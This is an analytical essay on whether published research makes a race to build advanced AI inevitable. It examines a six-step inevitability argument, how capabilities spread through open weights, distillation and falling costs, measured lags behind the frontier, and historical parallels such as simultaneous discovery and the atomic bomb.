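# Does public research make a race to build advanced AI inevitable, and is it right to race?

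## What is the argument that public research makes a race inevitable?

The argument from inevitability is a defence that developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) give for building a technology they themselves call dangerous. A developer is a company, laboratory or state project that trains such systems. Developers argue that because researchers have published the methods, somebody will use them, so careful people should build the technology first. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, both began with a version of this argument. Parts of it also appear in the writing of people who want nobody to build the technology, which suggests that the conclusion does not follow from the facts alone.

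The race is usually to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do nearly all the mental work people do, and the more capable systems that come after it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives two reasons for fear. First, when a system outperforms human experts, its developers may fail to make it pursue the goals they intended, a difficulty known as the alignment problem. Second, rapid progress may disrupt employment, economies and the balance of power between nations just when developers most need to work carefully.

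### What it takes to build a model

A language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers start with random weights, have the program predict what comes next in a stretch of text, and measure the error. An algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and the chips repeat this process an enormous number of times. Further training, on human ratings or on tasks with checkable answers, teaches the model to follow instructions. Several of the people who later founded Anthropic led the training of OpenAI's GPT-3, which had more than 173 billion weights.

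Anthropic lists training data, computation and better algorithms as the three main ingredients of AI progress. Computing power, or compute, comes mostly from graphics processing units (GPUs), and the amount used to train the largest models was growing about tenfold a year when Anthropic's founders began to study it in the mid-2010s. In 2019 some of them worked out "scaling laws", which let a developer predict how much a model will improve if it is larger and trains on more data. These laws are important to the argument that a race is inevitable because an imitator who knows them can roughly predict what its money will buy before spending it.

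Skilled staff are a fourth ingredient. Much of what they know is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down, such as how to rescue a training run that has started to go wrong.

Ideas are only one of the ingredients that can spread beyond a laboratory, and some ingredients spread more easily than others. Anyone can copy a published algorithm for free, but a chip serves one user at a time and an experienced engineer works for one employer. Weights are very expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to copy, and whoever has them can run and alter the model without repeating the training. Some developers keep their weights secret, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer can also copy much of a model's ability cheaply by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation.

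A race, in the sense that matters for safety, is a competition in which each developer gains by being first and can move faster by spending less on safety. Two drug companies competing to bring out the same medicine are not in such a race if a regulator holds both to the same trials, because neither can save time by skipping them. In AI, the prize is a place at the frontier, meaning the most capable systems that exist at a given moment, whether or not their makers have released them.

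### The argument in six steps

Set out in full, the reasoning looks like this. A "cautious" team is one that would take more precautions than its likely competitors.

1. The key ideas for building advanced AI are public. (Factual)
2. Public ideas let several parties build it. (Factual)
3. At least one of those parties will build it. (Strategic)
4. So a developer that abstains changes only who builds it. (Strategic)
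5. A cautious builder is safer than a careless one. (Factual)
6. So the cautious should build it first. (Moral)

People who give the argument seldom state all six steps, and the omissions hide some gaps. Step 2 holds only for a party that can get the chips, staff and money as well as the public ideas. Step 3 moves from what others could do to what they will do, which is a prediction about what they want and fear. Step 4 follows from step 3 only if the others would go ahead with the same speed and care whether or not the cautious team took part. Step 6 adds a moral principle that the earlier steps don't support, roughly that one may create a danger oneself to prevent a worse one.

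Whether a cautious developer lowers the risk by entering the race depends partly on how likely a careless one is to build AGI otherwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI would cause a catastrophe with a probability of 20 per cent if a careless developer built it and 10 per cent if a cautious one did, and that the cautious developer is sure to win if it enters. If the careless developer is certain to build when the cautious one stays out, entering halves the risk. But if the careless developer would then build with a probability of only 40 per cent, staying out leaves a risk of 0.4 × 20, or 8 per cent, which is lower than the 10 per cent risk from entering. In general, entry lowers the risk only if *c* < *q* × *r*, where *c* is the risk from the cautious builder, *r* is the risk from the careless one and *q* is the probability that the careless one builds if the cautious one stays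 out. If the careless developer is certain to build, *q* is 1 and only the comparison in step 5, of cautious with careless, matters. If that is less than certain, the cautious developer needs a larger safety advantage for entry to lower the risk.

The next sections examine each premise, starting with how much of the recipe is public and how far competitors lag behind the leaders.

### Who makes the argument

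The best-known early statement of the argument is an email that Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, sent to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman considered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and wrote, "I think the answer is almost definitely not." If it was going to happen anyway, it seemed good to him for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the people who built it would receive start-up-style pay. Musk replied two hours later that the idea was probably worth a conversation, and OpenAI was founded before the end of the year. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints Altman's email from the record of Musk's later lawsuit.

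The email goes almost directly from step 3 to step 6. Altman did not mention published research, and he gave no reason for thinking Google would be careless. The ingredient he had in mind was people, and he expected to recruit many of the "top ~50". He also planned to enter the race before pushing for restraint. Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* records that in June he suggested holding back a letter on regulation until the new laboratory had got going.

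Later correspondence among the founders shows a difficulty with step 5, which compares a cautious builder with a careless one. Somebody has to decide which is which, and here the entrants decided for themselves. In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, told Musk that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might create one, and Sutskever shared the fear. But Sutskever also said that the company structure then under negotiation gave Musk himself a path to absolute control. A little over two years after Altman's email, people who had entered the field to keep AGI out of the wrong hands had begun to wonder whether they could trust one another with it.

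In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and for two decades a leading voice of alarm about AI, wrote that people cannot simply decide not to build AGI, because "GPUs are everywhere" and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He predicted that two years after the leading actor is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, because better hardware and methods let ever weaker actors, with an ever smaller share of the world's computing power, do what only the leader could do before. If all the powerful actors held back together, they would only delay the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

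Yudkowsky gave no derivation for the two years or the five actors, and elsewhere in the same essay the gap is six months, or a year, or three. The numbers are best read as a guess at the order of magnitude. His conclusion is also more demanding than step 6. In his view, a careful developer who finishes first with a safe but weak system has achieved nothing, because a careless developer will finish a strong one some months later. The first developer would have to use its system for a "pivotal act", one powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AGI. The usual version of the argument leaves this out. It assumes that being first settles the outcome, which is false if the second system is just as dangerous as it would have been anyway.

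Yudkowsky has since drawn the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. *AGI Ruin* had mentioned a worldwide stop only as an exception, but in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) he called for one. He wanted governments to shut down all large GPU clusters and training runs, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power that anyone, including militaries, may use for training. The cap would have to fall over the years to make up for more efficient algorithms, a requirement that follows from his earlier premise about published methods.

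He differs from the developers mainly over step 5. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, holds that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would be fatal whichever group built it, "anywhere on the planet", as Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* summarises the thesis. If that is right, a cautious builder has no useful advantage over a careless one, and the first four steps, even if true, give nobody a reason to enter the race.

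Anthropic accepts step 5 and has built a company on it. *Claude's Constitution*, in which Askell and Carlsmith describe the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, puts the position most plainly. It calls the company's strategy "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. The condition that powerful AI is coming regardless covers most of steps 1 to 4. The document also concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably be developing AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. It thus attributes the present pace at least partly to a failure of coordination, and people can sometimes repair such failures.

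Anthropic's 2023 statement had relied more on the need for research. The company argued that some dangers may appear only in systems near human level and that some safety methods work only on large models, so a laboratory far behind the frontier could not do the most important safety work. This argument also depends on inevitability, because learning to control such systems would be much less urgent if nobody were going to build them. Anthropic admitted that research done for safety might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. For that reason it generally did not publish its capabilities work, and it kept the first version of Claude, trained in spring 2022, for safety research before offering it to the public. It also said that if safety proved essentially unsolvable, its role would be to warn people and help prevent the development of dangerous AI.

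In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", but that building it too fast is reckless. The appeal to benefits does not depend on inevitability, because someone who expects AI to do far more good than harm has a reason to build it even if nobody else would.

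Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, denied that Anthropic's strategy was ever to rush to build safe AI before others built unsafe AI. In what he calls the "Race to the Top", Anthropic influences other companies, which adopt published safety techniques and copy responsible practices when they see job candidates choosing Anthropic because of them. This route from caution to safety differs from the one in step 6 and does not strictly require finishing first. But Amodei concedes that it works better for the company in the lead and that being ahead also accelerates the field, so the two strategies can be hard to tell apart in practice. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read an earlier essay of Amodei's as affirming racing on the ground that others will go ahead regardless.

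### Four meanings of "inevitable"

People who call advanced AI inevitable may mean that someone will build it eventually, that someone will build it soon, that someone will build it whatever a particular developer does, or that developers will race to build it. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that someone will build advanced AI eventually. Public research supports this claim best, because nobody can make a published method secret again. But the claim would still be true after a delay of fifty years. Whether someone will build advanced AI soon depends much more on chips, money and staff, which a government can tax, ration or redirect even while the papers stay online.

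Altman's email depends on the claim that someone will build advanced AI whatever a particular developer does. This can be true of each developer separately without being true of all of them together. If only five companies can build a system and all five intend to, each can truthfully say that its own withdrawal would not stop the project, but no one would build the system if all five withdrew. The claim also raises the moral question of whether "someone else would have done it" excuses anything. This replaceability argument is familiar from other trades.

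The claim that a race is inevitable is about how AGI gets built, and it needs its own support. A single company far in the lead, or a joint project of several states, might build AGI without anyone gaining time by cutting safety. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) agrees that a race is under way but denies that anything about the future of AI is inevitable. He blames the race on a handful of unencumbered companies competing for market share and investors' cash, and argues that regulation can change what the market rewards. He also notes that Amodei's own company is currently winning the race.

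Amodei is closer to his critic on this last claim than he may appear. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but in the same essay he proposes legislation to slow frontier development, including speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors. That proposal makes sense only if people can still choose how fast and how carefully to develop AI even when the methods are public.

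## How much of what it takes is public, and how fast do capabilities spread?

The first step of the argument is that the key ideas for building advanced AI are public. This is true of the field's foundational ideas but much less true of the newest ones. The second step also depends on chips and staff, and the leaders can spend far more on both. Yet on most measures, the developers just behind the frontier have recently trailed it by three to seven months, less than their budgets alone would suggest. The explanation has to include diffusion, the spread of capabilities from the developers that had them first to everyone else.

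### What anyone can copy

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers described in a 2017 paper. Anyone can still read that paper, along with the ones on scaling laws. The leading developers have since become more secretive. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. In 2026, frontier companies sell access to their strongest models through interfaces they control, and keep the weights and training details private.

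Developers slightly behind the leaders publish more. Papers from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, explain how it cut the memory a model needs to generate text and made training on tasks with checkable answers cheaper. DeepSeek also lets anyone download its models' weights. Two other Chinese developers do the same: Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai), which makes the GLM models.

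However, a model's weights do not show how it was made or how to make a better one. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) reserves the term "open source" for models released with their training data and code, so that others can replicate them. Few models meet that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the full account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A few groups, such as the Allen Institute for AI with its OLMo models, publish everything, though their models are not among the strongest.

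So step 1 is about half right. The foundations are public, and so is much of what the followers have worked out for themselves. Most of what the leaders have discovered in the last few years is not public, at least until someone else discovers it too.

### What followers have to buy or learn

Chips are the most obvious obstacle. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, which makes its own chips on a smaller scale. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the capacity of a Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The next American data centres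 will cost tens of billions of dollars each, and each needs a correspondingly large power supply.

According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Most of the money goes to experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. A developer tries many ideas at small scale, finds that most fail or stop helping as the model grows, and keeps the rest. Published papers shorten that search but don't replace it. MiniMax and Zhipu can read everything the leaders have published, yet they still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

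Besides a model, the experiments produce tacit knowledge, such as which published tricks work together. This knowledge can spread when engineers change jobs, and Epoch AI gives moves from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral as an example. But people also move to where the pay is higher. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice what DeepSeek pays even after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Staff moves therefore spread know-how, but they don't obviously favour the developers that are behind.

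Data may be becoming a similar barrier. Almost anyone can get text from the web, but a company with millions of customers also sees which answers they accept or reject, and a follower with few users can't copy that feedback. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies an area where closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on user feedback.

### How a capability leaves the company that built it

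The knowledge that something can be done spreads most easily. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one developer shows that an approach works, others put serious effort into it, even if they know few of the details. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, using limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several other developers had their own reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute.

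Keeping weights secret does little to prevent this sort of imitation when the method is known and the model is cheap to train. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but held back the full version for fear of misuse. By August two students at Brown University had trained and released a copy, and in November OpenAI published the original. This example is a poor guide to the present, because no two students could now pay for a frontier training run.

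Publishing a model's weights spreads its capabilities at once, and the developer cannot undo the release. Theft would have the same effect. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable hard drive. When Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in early 2023, somebody posted the weights publicly within about a week. Anyone who has only the weights, stolen or not, still needs chips to run a large model and does not learn how to train its successor.

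#### Distillation

A developer that cannot get a competitor's weights can still distil the competitor's model by sending it many questions and training its own model on the replies. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

It is uncertain how much compute distillation saves. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into several smaller models. One with 32 billion weights scored 94 per cent on a set of mathematics problems, against 97 per cent for R1, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 29 per cent on a harder set, against 80 per cent for R1. Epoch AI thinks this and other patchy evidence suggests that distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of several, probably less than ten, if the copy is to have broad abilities and not just high marks in mathematics. Even with distillation, a model has to learn from its own trial and error to reason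 well across many kinds of task, and the follower must build the systems for that itself.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of the company's terms and its ban on commercial use in China. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts belonged to proxy services that resell access, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Some prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. Others had it grade answers against a list of criteria, so that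 the grades could be used to train another model.

Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign with high confidence, based on internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. In Moonshot's case, the request details matched the public profiles of senior staff. This evidence is specific, but it comes from one interested party, which used the same statement to argue for export controls on chips. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much the copies improved. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, far more than the 4 billion or so that are enough to distil R1. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of similar length, it obtained little more than one billion tokens, which looks more like help with particular skills than a wholesale copy.

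A second accusation followed in July. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology official, alleged that Moonshot had used large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, to build its own Kimi K3 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, replied publicly that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to do the research, distillation, training and release in fifteen days (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). China also rejected the charge and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026).

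Xia's dates are open to question. A comparison by the researcher Sebastian Raschka implies that Fable 5 was publicly available by about 9 June, which would have left five weeks. A developer can also add a round of distillation late in training without starting a new model. But Kratsios had not made a strong case either. Shen reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) that several researchers had pointed out the lack of evidence for the claim, and that some had drawn attention to K3's own technical innovations. Of the two accusations, the one from February is much better supported.

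### Why the same capability gets cheaper

Suppose that nobody leaked, stole or distilled anything. Capabilities would still spread, because the cost of reaching a given level keeps falling. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a simple model of how this works. A developer invests *i* dollars in compute. The state of hardware determines how many operations that money buys, and the state of algorithms determines how good a model those operations produce. Joined together, the two give

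*p* = *f*(*i*),

where *p* is the performance of the finished model. Hardware and algorithms both improve, so *f* rises over time: the same investment yields a higher *p* next year than this year.

The rise in *f* has two consequences, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect and the performance effect. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance takes less investment, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that the same investment yields better performance. Large spenders benefit from this as well as small ones, so the frontier advances while new developers reach its earlier level.

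If a capability costs $1 billion to reach today and the cost falls threefold a year, it will cost about $333 million after one year, $111 million after two and $37 million after three. By then, a company that could not have afforded it at the start can build it. But a developer that still spends $1 billion can build a model that would have cost $27 billion three years earlier.

Threefold is an illustrative figure, but a realistic one. The cost of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or nearly fourfold a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in rented compute in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of slightly more than threefold a year. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, while better algorithms halved the compute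 needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these trends give a similar rate, with costs falling about 3.6-fold a year.

Both effects are visible in the market. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. This is the access effect, applied to running a model instead of training one. Interconnects describes open models as being in "a state of perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which is the performance effect.

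Under this equation, the leaders' advantage could grow or shrink. It grows if they raise their spending faster than everyone else, as they have in the past, or if they keep their algorithmic discoveries to themselves, which makes their *f* higher than other developers'. It shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so extra spending can't produce much of a lead. Nobody knows whether the abilities that people fear in AGI have a ceiling, and a capability can be dangerous well below its ceiling. For safety, whether the tenth developer has reached a dangerous level of capability may matter more than whether the leader is still ahead.

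### How long the lag is

To measure a lag, researchers usually take the score of an open-weight model on some set of tests and look back for the first day on which a closed model had scored as high. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and counted only closed models that the public could use. Epoch AI has its own index, which combines many benchmarks, and has used it to compare Chinese with American models as well as open with closed ones. For cybersecurity there is Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also from Epoch AI, and a set of hacking tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which a government set up to evaluate such systems. These appear in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

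| What was compared | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, general index, 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 93 days |
| Best American open-weight model, same index and day | Raschka | 177 days |
| Open-weight models, general index, average from January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Chinese models against American ones, general index, average since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
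| Best open-weight model, cybersecurity index, October 2026 | Barry | 6 to 7 months |
| Leading open-weight models, hacking tests, July 2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |

Some of the differences between estimates come from the date each one counts to. Raschka's 93-day lag is based on Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag was 64 days when that model's weights came out on 4 November, and it grew to 93 because no better open-weight model appeared in the next 29 days. The end date also matters in cybersecurity. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, a level that closed models passed between March and April 2026, according to the scores that Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. That lag is six or seven months if counted to October, but four or five if counted to August, when Zhipu released the model.

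One of these intervals bears directly on dangerous capabilities. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help, and gave it only to selected defenders. Five months later Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that an open-weight model had strong abilities of the same kind. In July AISI had warned that its results up to then could not predict whether open-weight models would match that jump. (Whether defenders can make good use of such an interval is a separate question.)

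Open models are not catching up steadily. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which charts one general index, shows a lag of almost ten months around the end of 2024 and as little as 2.2 months in 2026. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a straight line to similar data and found that the gap would close on 3 December 2026. He doubted this result because the average lag across eighteen benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka put the gap on 3 December at three months. AISI did find that the lag in hacking tests had narrowed, from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 to 4 to 7 months now. But Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has suggested that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

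### Why the true gap is probably wider

Once a benchmark's questions are public, a developer can train for them, on purpose or by accident. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks, 9 public and 8 private. Open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. Public benchmarks may especially overstate the abilities of distilled models, since a developer can choose which of the stronger model's skills to copy and will naturally choose those that people measure.

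Followers also look closer to the leaders on short questions than on long tasks. DeepSeek's V4 Pro holds that record of 2.2 months on the general index, where it matched Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. But when AISI had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months before V4 Pro and was not the best closed model of its time. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence than its larger set of short tasks, because it has only a few such networks. A similar gap appeared when Epoch AI gave six leading models eleven tasks from its own office work. Mantell and Stewart report that the closed models did well on coding and data analysis, while the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined tasks like these.

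Test ceilings also distort comparisons between models. When the best models score 97 per cent on a test, a follower at 95 looks level with them, even though the leaders may have gained abilities the test doesn't measure. An index that keeps changing its tests avoids this problem but makes it harder to compare one year with another. Measuring the gap in months can also mislead, because if progress speeds up, a four-month lag covers a larger difference in what the models can do than it did before.

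Some errors make the followers look further behind than they are. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. They were also cheaper to run. An attempt on the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the Claude models it matched. The lower cost could make up for part of the lag for somebody who wants to attack many targets.

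The largest omission is models that nobody outside a company can test. All the general measurements count the lag from when a closed model becomes available, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic held back its first Claude from spring 2022 until March 2023, so a developer that matched it on the day of release would have appeared to have no lag, despite being most of a year behind. Followers also have private models, so the true lag is the measured one plus the time the leader waited before release, minus the time the follower waited. The true lag is longer than the measured one whenever leaders hold their models back for longer than followers do. Leaders have more reasons to wait, because they have more safety testing to do and, being ahead, lose less by waiting. Outsiders cannot tell how much longer the true lag is.

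### Why followers keep up

Even with some allowance for these errors, the followers are closer to the leader than one would expect. In the model of Pilz and colleagues, if the cost of a given level of capability falls by a factor of *r* each year and both budgets stay the same, a developer with 1/*k* of the leader's budget reaches the leader's present level after log *k* / log *r* years. For a tenfold difference in budgets and a threefold annual fall in costs, that is 2.1 years. Budgets have not stayed the same, and if both triple every year, the lag falls to about one year, because the leader built its older models with smaller budgets. If costs also fall tenfold a year instead of threefold, the lag is eight months. Only this last estimate comes near the measured lags, and it is still longer than three or four months.

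Part of the remainder may be skill. Developers that are short of compute have good reason to use it well, and DeepSeek's methods are real inventions that the leaders have been free to copy. But much of what closes the gap comes from the leaders. They pay for the experiments that show which approaches work, then reveal the answer by releasing a product. They also sell the outputs on which others train. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was under way. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours, so the release that put Anthropic ahead also gave MiniMax a better model to copy.

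In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei wrote that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, but that distillation can bring it "to within a few months of the US frontier". If he is right, Chinese developers are close behind partly because of what the leaders themselves release, and that closeness is one of the usual reasons given for haste.

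This weakens the step in the argument from "several parties could build it" to "abstaining changes only who builds it", because that step assumes that the followers' speed doesn't depend on what the leader does. A leader that slowed down or kept its best models for selected customers would also slow those who learn from it. But one company's restraint would have little effect while an equally strong model was on sale elsewhere, and in October Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the same score on Epoch AI's cyber index. Hardware would also keep getting cheaper, and followers would keep doing their own research, whatever the leaders did. Still, the gap of a few months between followers and the frontier depends partly on what the leaders publish, release and allow others to distil.

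## If a technology can be built, will someone build it?

Step 3 of the argument assumes that a developer that could catch up with the frontier will decide to do so. The history of invention gives this assumption some support, because people working separately have often had the same idea at about the same time. But states have also declined to build weapons they could have built, and some well-understood techniques have gone almost unused.

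### Simultaneous discovery

Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both claimed the telephone in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor.

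Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in 1961. He proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", so the discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). Many of Henry Cavendish's results, for instance, remained unknown after his death, and other scientists rediscovered them. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) gives two conditions under which discoveries become "virtually inevitable". The necessary knowledge and tools must have accumulated, and enough investigators must have turned their attention to the problem. Both conditions now hold for AI, but the second depends on what people choose to work on, which can change.

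Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to measure how often researchers independently make the same discovery, which a list of examples can't show. Structural biologists deposit their models of proteins in a shared database before publication, so researchers can see when two teams have worked on the same protein at once. This happened with 2.9 per cent of proteins. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics suggests a similar rate, about 2.5 per cent per project.

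Clancy uses such rates to estimate what would happen if a scientist dropped an idea. If the probability that somebody else publishes it in any one year is *p*, the chance that nobody does so in *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 2 to 3 per cent, the idea has a 54 to 67 per cent chance of staying unpublished for twenty years. With *p* at 10 per cent, that falls to 12 per cent. Clancy thinks a rate of about 10 per cent is plausible for ideas that people can see will be important, because more teams pursue them. Most ideas have no such backup, as American mathematicians discovered when the Cold War ended and they gained access to Soviet work on problems they had failed to solve for decades.

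People expect better ways to train AI models to be important, so if one company missed the next one, another would probably find it. But most of the discoveries on the 1922 list were cheap. Bell and Gray each needed a workshop and some backers, and Darwin didn't need anyone's approval to develop his theory of natural selection. To build a frontier model, an organisation has to commit billions of dollars to chips and power, and simultaneous discovery is weak evidence about whether anyone will do that.

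### Bostrom's conjecture and its condition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has given the most careful statement of the view that whatever can be built will be built. His "technological completion conjecture", from *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. On this view, neglecting a line of research would only delay the result. Researchers might reach the same capability by an indirect route, or general progress might make the direct route so easy that even a tiny effort would succeed. General progress is already having this effect in AI, where the cost of reaching a given level of performance is falling.

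Bostrom did not treat the conjecture as certain. Some possible technologies may be too hard to develop, however long people try. People may also never develop a technology that they could have developed, even if research continues. And the conjecture applies only if research continues, so someone who accepts it can still expect research to end.

The disagreement over AI is about that condition, but in a narrower form than Bostrom's. His condition concerns science and technology as a whole, which hardly anyone proposes to stop. People who want to halt AGI want to stop one line of work, everywhere and for a long time, while other research continues. The conjecture implies that they would eventually fail. But if they succeeded, people would never develop a technology they could have developed, and the conjecture would be false. So the conjecture can't prove that they will fail. The argument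 that somebody will build AGI because efforts to build it will continue assumes what advocates of a halt want to change.

Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't predict when a technology will be built, so it gives developers no reason to hurry. Bostrom acknowledged that funding decisions can bring some capabilities sooner than others, and added that obtaining a capability does not mean using it.

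### The atomic bomb

Nuclear weapons are the obvious example of a technology that somebody was bound to build once the science was public. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, in late 1938, and the news reached physics laboratories around the world early in 1939. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and had kept his patent on it secret. He now urged colleagues not to publish their follow-up measurements, in case German scientists used them. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway. Weart, a historian of physics, writes that physicists' self-censorship took more than a year to become fairly complete.

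Withholding one measurement probably helped to hold back Germany, a very capable competitor, even though the secrecy came late and fission was already public. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a cheap material for sustaining a chain reaction in a reactor. Fermi was furious, but gave way when a senior colleague sided with Szilard. In Germany, Walther Bothe's own measurement made graphite look unsuitable, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead.

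Szilard also helped to start the American programme. He and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939 to urge him to begin it, because they feared a German bomb. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) describes what followed, drawing mainly on books by the historian Richard Rhodes and the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg. Roosevelt approved the programme in October 1941, and in its peak year it cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP. Germany considered a similar effort and decided against it in June 1942. Its physicists and its armaments minister, Albert Speer, thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany was also short of raw materials and workers, and Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading scientist, could not guarantee that the explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere.

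The Americans continued to believe they were racing Hitler. Joseph Rotblat resigned after learning in late 1944 that there was no German bomb programme, and he was the only scientist to leave for that reason.

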